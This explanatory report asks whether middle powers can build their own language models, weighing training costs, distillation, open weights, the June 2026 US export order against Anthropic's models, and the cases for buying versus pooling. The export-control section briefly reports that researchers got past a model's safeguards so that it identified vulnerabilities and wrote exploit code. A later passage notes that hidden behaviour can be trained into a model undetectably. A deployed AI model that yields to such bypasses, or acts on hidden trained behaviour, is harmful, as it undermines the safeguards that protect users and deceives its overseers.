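# Can middle powers train their own advanced AI models? What published reinforcement-learning recipes change and what they leave hard

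## What it takes to build a language model, and what "sovereign" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies in the United States and China make most of the capable ones. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to the Washington think tank Brookings (*Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Most other countries rent access to these models or download the ones released for free. A growing number of governments want to know whether they could train their own instead.

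### Middle powers and sovereignty

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, uses the common term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. By this definition, a country that reached the frontier (the most capable models in existence, released or not) on its own would no longer be a middle power. The definition sets no lower limit, but in practice the literature covers countries with the wealth, industry or research base to attempt a model. Brookings writes about Europe, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House drew on workshops with people from France, Belgium, the UK, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build the Swiss and Singaporean models,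 add Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and India.

Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which is broad enough to cover a government that only negotiates good terms with an American cloud company. A sovereign *model* is a narrower idea. It is one that a country can train, change and run without the permission of another state or a foreign company. People disagree about how much of the supply chain the country must also control. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction even if the model is developed in Japan. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible for any country, including the two superpowers.

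### From raw text to finished model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Training "from scratch" means starting from random numbers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

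Few developers publish what each stage consumes, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of the model family of the same name. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reported the chip time for every stage. The table combines information from both papers on the final training runs of the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters. The chips are Nvidia H100s.

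| Stage | What the model trains on | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, scientific papers, code | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,000 |
| Mid-training (two runs) | Selected text, maths, code, instructions | 100 billion each | 29,000 |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 100 billion | 23,500 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | Worked examples of good answers | 22 billion each | 18,000 |
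| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | not given | 660 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at problems | 19 billion | 96,000 |

Preparing the **data** comes first, and it takes more labour than chips. Ettinger and colleagues collected 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, removed duplicates, converted scientific PDFs to plain text and then chose the mixture. For a country with a small language, much of the text it wants does not exist online. The developers of SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, told Lu and colleagues that they had to gather material on rural farming and migrant workers' lives through field interviews. They also said that copyright owners raised their prices after well-known lawsuits. The Swiss team behind Apertus, a 2025 model, used only public web data and found that filtering it was the time-consuming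 part.

In **pre-training**, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant. Pre-training Olmo took nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 86% of the chip time in the table. That is a small run by current standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It also needs engineers who can keep such a cluster working, and Lu and colleagues describe people with large-scale pre-training experience as extremely scarce.

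**Mid-training** works the same way but uses a much smaller, better selection of text, weighted towards what the later stages will need. The Olmo team ran it twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights, then taught the model to handle long documents. The final runs use little computing compared with the experiments needed to find the right mixture of text. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments took 97.5% of the chip time spent on mid-training and data mixing.

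Everything after that is post-training. In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Many teams, including Olmo's, add a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same question to shift the model towards the better one. People used to write most of these examples by hand, but models now write many of them.

**Reinforcement learning** replaces examples with trial and error. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scorer is a program that can check the answer, such as a test suite for code or the known solution to a sum, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It requires problems, checkers and, most of all, time for the model to write its attempts, or rollouts. Olmo's rollouts averaged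 more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that update the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time while other chips generated the rollouts.

**Evaluation** runs alongside the other stages, because developers choose between options by testing them. In fine-tuning, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours on testing, merging and confirming the result. Before pre-training, they had to work out which tests are informative for a small trial model, since small models score no better than chance on many hard ones. National teams may also have to write their own tests, as SEA-LION's developers did when they found no good ones for Lao or Khmer.

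The table leaves out two things that are important for a newcomer. It counts only the runs that worked, whereas Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 project to experiments, failed runs and other development. It also leaves out the people. The Olmo 3 report has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors, and the institute had already built at least one earlier generation of the model.

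### Four terms that carry much of the argument

A **reasoning model** writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This can greatly improve its results on hard problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 American school mathematics competition with one try at each, against 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Reasoning comes mostly from post-training, so a developer can make both a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same base, as the Olmo team did. A country can therefore train every weight itself and still not have a reasoning model. On the 2025 edition of the same competition, Ettinger and colleagues measured 78.1% for their best Olmo reasoning model and 0.1% for the instruction-following version of Apertus, which has more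 than twice as many parameters. Reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gap, because Olmo's earlier training stages also included reasoning examples.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation alone cannot take developers past the best model whose outputs they can get. *Typhoon T1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model built by a Thai team, calls distillation a shortcut. The team did without it because they wanted to understand how such models come about. Microsoft AI (2026) also stresses that it trained its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, without distilling anyone else's. A national programme that relies on distillation may produce a model that performs well but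 learn little from making it, and it depends on somebody else for the outputs it trains on.

An **open-weight model** is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it after release, which makes it safer to depend on than a rented service. Developers of fully open models, such as Olmo and Apertus, also publish the data and code. Lu and colleagues note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, so a government that adapts one cannot fully know what went into it.

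**Mixture of experts** is a design that makes large models cheaper to train and run. The developer splits parts of the network into many sections, called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, the router picks 8 of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token. These are called its *active* parameters.

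A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to the computing needed to train it, which follows the number of active parameters much more closely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million GPU-hours for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, took about 7 million GPU-hours. Part of DeepSeek's saving came from lower-precision arithmetic. All of a model's parameters, active or not, still have to fit in the chips' memory.

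### Three targets

"Training a national model" can mean three quite different undertakings.

The least demanding option is to adapt an open-weight model by continuing its training on local text and then repeating some or all of post-training. Singapore did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 76,000 GPU-hours. A smaller version, built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma, needed eight chips for roughly a week. The government controls the resulting weights, but it inherits the original developer's choices and relies on someone continuing to release good models.

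The second target is to train a national model from scratch, below the frontier. Apertus, also with 70 billion parameters, took around 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips. That is roughly eighty times what Singapore used for its adaptation, though the ratio is inexact because the chips differ somewhat. The version of this target closest to the frontier is to be a fast follower, a developer that stays a roughly constant number of months behind the best. This is a much heavier commitment than training a single model, because commercial developers replace their versions within months to about a year and the follower has to keep repeating the work.

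The third is to reach the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, on evidence from before December 2025. Microsoft trained the base for MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and 30 trillion tokens, according to *MAI-1*, a reference note on the company's models. The result is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with models of similar size, which is short of claiming that it has reached the frontier.

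Evidence about one target is of little use for judging the others. When a university group gets good results from a downloaded model, the result is relevant to the first target but hardly at all to the third.

### How the question arose

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1. The company attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts in which accuracy rose with more of this training, but it did not publish the method. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Other developers now knew that the approach worked but had to guess how to carry it out.

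On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, with downloadable weights, a permissive licence and a report on how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the next day in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called R1 a turning point for a field that until then had no clear founding paper, and took it as further proof that technical recipes do not normally protect a company's lead for long. DeepSeek also showed that it could pass R1's abilities to existing open-weight models by distillation.

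Government plans grew over the same period. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron called AI a question of sovereignty, and that month the European Union announced InvestAI, an effort to mobilise €200 billion. South Korea had domestic consortia compete for public support, and Japan selected Noetra. R1 did not start this trend. Singapore had decided to build a model in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the Swiss decision followed from a new public supercomputer. But R1 changed the argument about feasibility, because governments could no longer assume that the method was secret.

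How much that is worth to a middle power depends on four things. The first is whether the knowledge is public. Interconnects noted at once that DeepSeek had left out its training data and the details of its reinforcement-learning infrastructure, and warned that the method needs a very strong base model. The second is whether the skill is available, since some of what experienced teams know is tacit and has never been published. The third is whether the country can afford enough computing power for the failed runs as well as the final one. The fourth is whether it can find the people while the models they set out to match are still worth matching.

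## The case for building national models

The case for building national models rests on three claims. The United States can cut foreigners off from its best models. The open-weight models that might replace them may stop appearing, or may come from a country the user does not trust. A government that relies on AI for defence or essential services therefore needs a model that nobody abroad can switch off, even if better ones exist. Until June 2026, the first claim was mostly a prediction.

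### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through the programme.

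On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the US Commerce Department, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models, including its own foreign employees. The firm calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

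Accounts of the reason for the order differ. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, and traced the order to a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in that result. For a foreign government, it hardly matters who was right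 about the safeguards, because either way a letter from one department to a company cut off users in allied countries within hours.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models for pre-release testing.

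### How allies responded

The order cut off South Korea's cybersecurity agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics from Mythos, which they had gained access to only that month, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), a report in The Korea Times. Ha Jung-woo, until recently a senior presidential adviser on AI, wrote that Korea should keep cooperating abroad while securing its own capabilities. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, challenged journalists to name a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi,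 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

Even so, governments first wanted access to the American models. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron led talks on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he called the order "strictly nationalist" and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

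The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, goes further in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It warns against assuming that somebody else's models will always be available and giving up model development to concentrate on applications. It asks European states to reserve part of their publicly funded supercomputers for frontier research. The council also points out that data centres in France would not help by themselves, because an American company could still switch off its services there.

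The episode is weaker evidence for national models than these reactions suggest. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, or models from its American competitors, and a national model below the frontier would probably have been worse than any of these. Such a model would have been useful only if the order had covered all American models. The June order did show that the US government can cut off access to a model overnight and will not necessarily exempt allies.

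### From lost access to a national model

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in the newsletter Features and Targets, makes the argument most fully. It discusses the restricted release of Mythos but not the June order, so it seems to predate the withdrawal. Its author joined the British government as part of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The author presents the essay as an attempt to make the strongest case for the other side.

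The author accepts that most people can manage with a model somewhat behind the best. The case for building rests on fields in which an adversary can exploit a small gap or a competitor can build on it, chiefly national security and markets where the leader takes most of the business. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that the gap justifies an all-out race if it amounts to a few percentage points. In an interview for *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), she recommended smaller, more efficient models instead. The two positions are compatible for a tax office or a school but conflict over defence. The author's case is harder to make there, because a national model below the frontier still leaves a gap that adversaries can exploit. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay against building, Leicht calls having weaker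 AI than one's adversaries a security deficit that no country can accept. The author answers that a country should keep buying American models for these uses and have its own ready for when it cannot buy them, because a weaker model is still better than none.

Next comes the reliability of American supply. The author lists several reasons for companies and officials to restrict access:

- Developers hold back models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has released some systems only to approved users.
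- They fear distillation by competitors, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on universities, research organisations and start-ups as a result.
- Washington can use access as a favour. The US Treasury secretary reportedly used a visit to Tokyo to tell the Japanese government that selected banks would get Mythos.

Restrictions can also be much milder than a ban. A supplier can ration use, slow responses or serve foreigners later. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

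American companies, however, want foreign customers, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to have allies build on American technology. The author concedes that profit may keep access broad, and the return of Fable 5 in under three weeks fits that view. But commercial pressure gives more protection against a long, general cut-off than against a short or partial one, or against conditions attached to renewal.

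Governments could use open-weight models instead of building their own. They can keep the models they already have, but the author worries about future releases. Frontier models cost billions to develop, and that money is hard to recover if the models are given away. Alibaba, which had long released open models, did not release the weights of its two latest Qwen models. Meta withheld those of Muse Spark, partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds. American companies still release open models, but these are weaker than the ones they sell. Chinese developers release better ones, but the author considers them unusable where AI matters most, because a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model and researchers have no reliable way to find it.

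Brookings is less worried. Its paper observes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost almost nothing to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for training another general-purpose model, and it favours adapting those models wherever that can be done securely. Chatham House takes a middle position, arguing that depending on foreign open models is much better than depending on proprietary ones but is still dependence. How much that dependence matters depends on what the model is used for. Few people would object to a Chinese model that summarises planning applications on the government's own machines, but an intelligence service has reason to refuse one.

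### What a fallback is worth

The author proposes a state-backed laboratory, supported by domestic companies that want an alternative to American suppliers. It would gather the country's scattered engineers and chips and train general models, on which firms and security agencies could build specialised systems with their own data. It would provide an "always-on fallback" when access is severely limited, and would strengthen the country's negotiating position even while access is good.

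A national model can strengthen a country's bargaining position by giving it a better alternative to an American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model is worth 100 to a country and the best alternative is worth 60. Losing access to the American model would leave the country 40 worse off, so it might make concessions worth up to 40 to keep access. A national model worth 70 would reduce that loss to 30. A national model worth 50 would make no difference, because the country already has a better alternative, unless it does not trust that alternative for the purpose in question.

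This explains why the author wants the laboratory to "extend the open-source frontier", a more ambitious goal than the word "fallback" suggests. A laboratory that has to stay ahead of the best open-weight models is a fast follower and has to train new models every year. But for sensitive work where a government rules out Chinese models, the national model only has to beat open models from trusted countries, which the author says lag behind.

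### The steel precedent

Economists would normally advise against such a laboratory. The principle of comparative advantage holds that a country gains by specialising in what it produces cheaply relative to the other things it could produce, and importing the rest. In 1969 the World Bank applied this principle to South Korea and recommended that it develop machinery rather than steel. Korea had no iron ore reserves and limited domestic demand. Steelmaking needed much capital and skilled labour, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, already served the largest market nearby. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the planned Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO).

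Korea built the steelworks anyway. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its production costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. In a 1991 review, the bank acknowledged that it had not expected Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage. The author calls this *dynamic* comparative advantage. Relative costs depend partly on earlier investment and practice, so a country can sometimes become strong in an industry by entering it while still weak.

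The steel industry resembles AI in some respects. Both require a lot of capital and scarce skills, both supply the rest of the economy, and in both a newcomer faces an efficient foreign leader. But POSCO had advantages that a national AI laboratory would lack.

One difference between steel and AI is the pace of change. The basic process for making steel from ore changed slowly, and a plant could run for decades. POSCO needed about twelve years to earn the World Bank's praise, which is longer than large language models have existed. If a laboratory takes that long to match today's best model, that model will be obsolete by then.

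Steel was also a stable product. Buyers could get the grade they needed from any mill that met the specification, so POSCO could win customers on price without inventing anything. AI buyers, by contrast, often want the most capable model available, and those who care mainly about price can download a model for free, which is hard to undercut.

Korea could buy ore from several countries, whereas advanced AI chips come mostly from one American company, Nvidia, under the same export-control system that stopped Fable 5. Chips already delivered keep working, so a national model has some real protection, but only until the country needs more chips.

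The essay does not mention that Japanese steelmakers helped plan POSCO's first steelworks and trained its engineers. No leading AI company offers a competitor comparable help with its current methods.

POSCO is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. It shows that a confident expert judgement about comparative advantage can be wrong, but not how often countries succeed when they ignore such advice. The essay proposes something less ambitious than what POSCO achieved, since a fallback does not have to outsell competitors. For that purpose, the most useful part of the precedent is that skill grew with practice.

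### Enough capacity to keep a choice

Two think tanks share the worry about dependence but ask for different things. Chatham House, writing four months before the June order, offers middle powers four strategies, and a national general-purpose model is not essential to any of them:

- **Specialise:** become indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain, as the Netherlands is in chip-making machines, and trade that position for guaranteed access to advanced models.
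- **Align:** commit to one superpower in return for privileged access, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the US, while keeping enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and leave if the terms get worse.
- **Share:** pool money with other countries for data centres or for models in chosen fields.
- **Hedge:** mix suppliers, adapt several open-weight models, and build real independence only for defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services.

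For countries that hedge, the paper also recommends setting money aside and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance, so that they can switch quickly if a supplier cuts access. This is also a fallback, and for most government services it costs less than a laboratory. Chatham House accepts that a national model could build public trust, but thinks a middle power is unlikely to develop one without outside help.

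Brookings, writing after the order, proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the work that requires scale, including major training runs and some research on general models, and each country would control its own applications. The joint effort would focus on AI for robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched and a hospital or grid operator may refuse a Chinese system however low its price. A first joint project could grow out of Noetra, the Japanese venture, and governments would commit part of their purchasing in advance so that it has customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, while the EU's current tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money.

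Such a coalition could provoke the pressure it is meant to withstand. Brookings says Washington might threaten to put conditions on chip licences, and cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, to countries that had signed a US statement on AI. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, diversifying suppliers, making software portable and keeping open-weight models in reserve, but admits that none of this would close the gap in computing power.

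### The assumption about knowledge

Any plan to train a model assumes that a competent newcomer can read what others have published and start near where they left off. If so, a government mainly has to find money, chips and capable engineers. Otherwise, most of the money spent on its first model or two will go to relearning what other developers already know. Chatham House comes closest to stating this assumption when it attributes many national AI efforts to mutual learning, made possible by openness about models and training data. It takes experiments to find out whether the published recipes work for other developers.

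*Against Comparative Advantage* includes an argument that weakens its own case. The paper predicts that independent open-source developers will fall behind because the leading companies have data and training environments that a publication cannot supply. Records of how millions of people use a product can provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning, and the best practice environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) are expensive and sometimes sold under exclusive contracts. A new national laboratory would start without either. It might get private data from the companies that back it, as the paper suggests, and a state could pay for environments. The laboratory may therefore be able to make up the shortfall, but it would need more than the published recipe.

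Developers may also stop publishing their recipes. A developer that stops releasing weights to protect its revenue has the same reason to stop explaining its methods. Papers that are already public will remain available, so a country that starts now can use everything published so far. If publication stops, its engineers would need to be able to develop new methods themselves to keep up.

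## The case for buying access or pooling everything

Other writers share the worry about American reliability but think a national model is the wrong response. They believe no middle power can reach the frontier alone. If so, a country can either buy access to the best models and bargain for guarantees, or join a coalition large enough to build one. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues for buying. He estimates that building would cost about $500 billion over four years.

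### Why a national attempt would fail

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht says a frontier developer needs capital, energy, chips, talent and a way to turn its models into revenue. He thinks every country except the US and China is already outmatched on these.

American companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that argues for a joint project. Private investors elsewhere could not match this, so taxpayers would have to. The memo puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Those shares reflect decisions that companies made years ago, and the sites opening in America in 2026 are far larger than those behind its current lead. Leicht objects that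 even the most ambitious plans elsewhere would only match what America had a year earlier. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) say in *The AI Divide* that the two superpowers also employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers.

Revenue is the hardest of these for a government to supply. A leading developer sells its newest model at a premium and spends the income on the next one, while a developer just behind it spends nearly as much but has nothing exclusive to sell. Leicht's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has been renting a large cluster to its competitor Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

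Some researchers hope to avoid the contest by finding a new kind of AI that needs much less computing. Leicht considers this possible but unlikely to favour newcomers. Looking for new methods also takes many experiments, and the leading laboratories have introduced several new methods without losing their lead.

He also thinks a failed attempt would do harm, because national laboratories fail slowly and send encouraging reports along the way, so ministers put off other measures until the money has gone. Ministers may also push firms and officials to use an inferior product. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who struggle with home-grown video-call software, then give up and use the phone. He would allow limited support for companies such as Mistral, as long as it does not hinder imports.

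### What a buyer can bargain for

A supplier can overcharge a customer, ration it or cut it off, and Leicht recommends a different defence against each. To guard against overcharging, governments should build their software to work with several companies' models so that they can switch. Rationing is harder to guard against because nobody can stockpile AI services, but a country can spread its purchases across suppliers and host more data centres. He admits that no importer can eliminate the risk of a cut-off, but a country can run its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home and help sustain a fast follower among its close allies. He suggests Mistral as a shared European fallback.

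His main proposal is to trade computing power for access. American companies are short of data centres, so a country could offer them a gigawatt of capacity within about two years in return for "access parity", meaning that its market gets each model when the American market does. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI, that he would rather negotiate with the companies than with Washington. Companies that had invested abroad would have a reason to lobby against restrictions, and Leicht adds in *Cut Off* (May 2026) that the host could switch off the power if they broke the agreement. Forethought, a research organisation, also wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

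No deal included such a guarantee when Leicht gave the interview in June 2026. A technology agreement between Britain and the US had stalled after the US brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI had pulled back from its planned British data centre. At the G7 summit that month, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of the proposal.

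Parity may not have helped in June either. Leicht calls the withdrawal of Fable 5 a red herring, since American customers lost the model too and a parity clause would have been honoured. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A company that could check would have had to break its parity promise. A parity clause therefore protects a country against a supplier that favours its home market, but much less against the US government. Leicht himself thinks access to models that Washington restricts on security grounds would depend mostly on meeting shared security standards.

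The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the whole bargain. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she describes it as Europe giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and becoming more dependent in return. She is especially critical of a later essay in which Leicht proposes combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models.

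Supporters of importing models would spend the savings on putting AI to use. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie paper, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They leave open how to guarantee access, how to reform public services and which parts of the AI economy a country could make its own. They also ask how a state would support its citizens if income moved from wages to capital and from its own economy to the countries that build AI. But as a country comes to rely more on imported models, it also stands to lose more if the supply stops.

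### The $500 billion alternative

In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the June order, Leicht (2026) considers the alternative. He argues that if American access really were unreliable and the best models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, a country would need its own frontier model at almost any price, and only a coalition could pay for one. He is not certain of either premise.

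The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join while their relations with Washington still seem worth protecting. Members would commit most of their money and facilities at the start, with no way to take them back, because the US could otherwise tempt them away one at a time.

The coalition would set up a company and run it like an American AI lab, with a small group of founders in charge. The company would buy roughly half of the AI sector in the member countries, including teams from Mistral and Cohere, but drop the old structures, which Leicht thinks have lost credibility with top researchers. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank to deal with the company, so officials stay out of the technical work. The public would carry the early risk and own the shares,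 as governments did with Airbus.

Leicht gives a figure for each part of the project:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation for households, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the new sites open | 25 |
| Grid improvements and power generation | 10 |
| Electricity | 3 |
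| Use of foreign coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The largest item is about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Leicht assumed that the project would need about as much computing power as one major American laboratory already plans to add, rather than calculating the needs of a particular model. The project would serve fewer customers than such a laboratory but might do more research. He considers the low training costs quoted for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final run. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments, for much larger post-training than in 2025, and for the coding agents that now do a good deal of its work.

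He warns that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he trusts the order of magnitude. The electricity figure shows how rough they are. Running 5.5 gigawatts for a year takes about 48 terawatt-hours, which would cost nearly $3 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, so his figure covers about one year at full load. Correcting the electricity figure would hardly change the total, which depends on the number of chips. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, bringing the price to $600 billion or more for a start in December 2026.

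The US could refuse to license the chips however much the coalition offered to pay, so the coalition would threaten to withhold things that American chip supply depends on, such as the lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply by the blogger guywj, points out that owning ASML has so far brought the Dutch more American pressure, not less, because Washington can retaliate through security, finance and trade. The reply proposes that middle powers pool their strong positions in the supply chain and bargain for access first, then use the same alliance to build a model if bargaining fails. Either plan would collapse if members defected, but the coalition would lose much less if it had only tried bargaining.

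Leicht thinks that, if all went well, the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, but he ends the essay by saying that in the real world none of it will happen. He writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as a demonstration that the idea fails once somebody works out what it requires. He still prefers trading with the US, but would change his mind if governments found the will to pay and the US either blocked the computing-for-access deals or stopped chips from reaching even allied data centres.

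### The dilemma about fast followers

Leicht argues that settling for a fast follower also makes no sense for a government that finds spending $500 billion absurd. If the US keeps its best models to itself and those models are vital to security and the economy, a follower's model will be too weak to help. If access stays open, a country can import better models for far less money.

He also doubts that followers can keep up. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguishes two kinds of follower. One does all its own research, but more slowly than the leaders, so it costs almost as much as a frontier laboratory and never has the best product. The other copies what works for the leaders and often distils their models. That is cheaper, but it becomes much harder if the leaders stop selling their best models openly. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning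 worked, but competitors would not learn even that from a model that only American agencies could use.

The dilemma applies when a country badly needs the best models, as in Leicht's closed world, but many uses do not require them. Leicht concedes that a lead of a few months matters little in industrial research if a new product takes two years to reach the market anyway. A follower's models could be good enough for such work even if the country had no access to the best ones.

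However, this exception is narrow. The US has most reason to restrict the newest models, and Anthropic's older models kept running in June. A country would lose ordinary AI services only in a much broader cut-off, and it could then use open-weight models it had already downloaded. It would need a follower only if it did not trust those models with certain work, or once they became too old.

Access can also be partial. In *Cut Off*, a month before the June order, Leicht expected American security agencies to get a new model first, then selected companies that could use it to fix weaknesses, then firms that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, often in a limited form and with too little capacity to use it fully. Some of this had already happened. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had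 received access to Mythos, while the EU had received an offer of access only after talks with Anthropic.

Delayed access to American models is, on its own, a weak reason for a country to train a follower model. Leicht puts followers such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier, so a restricted American model that reaches foreigners after three or four months would still arrive first. Rationing and high prices are better reasons, because a country that holds a model's weights can run it as much as its chips allow. But free open-weight models offer the same advantage, so the country's model would have to be better than those or more trusted.

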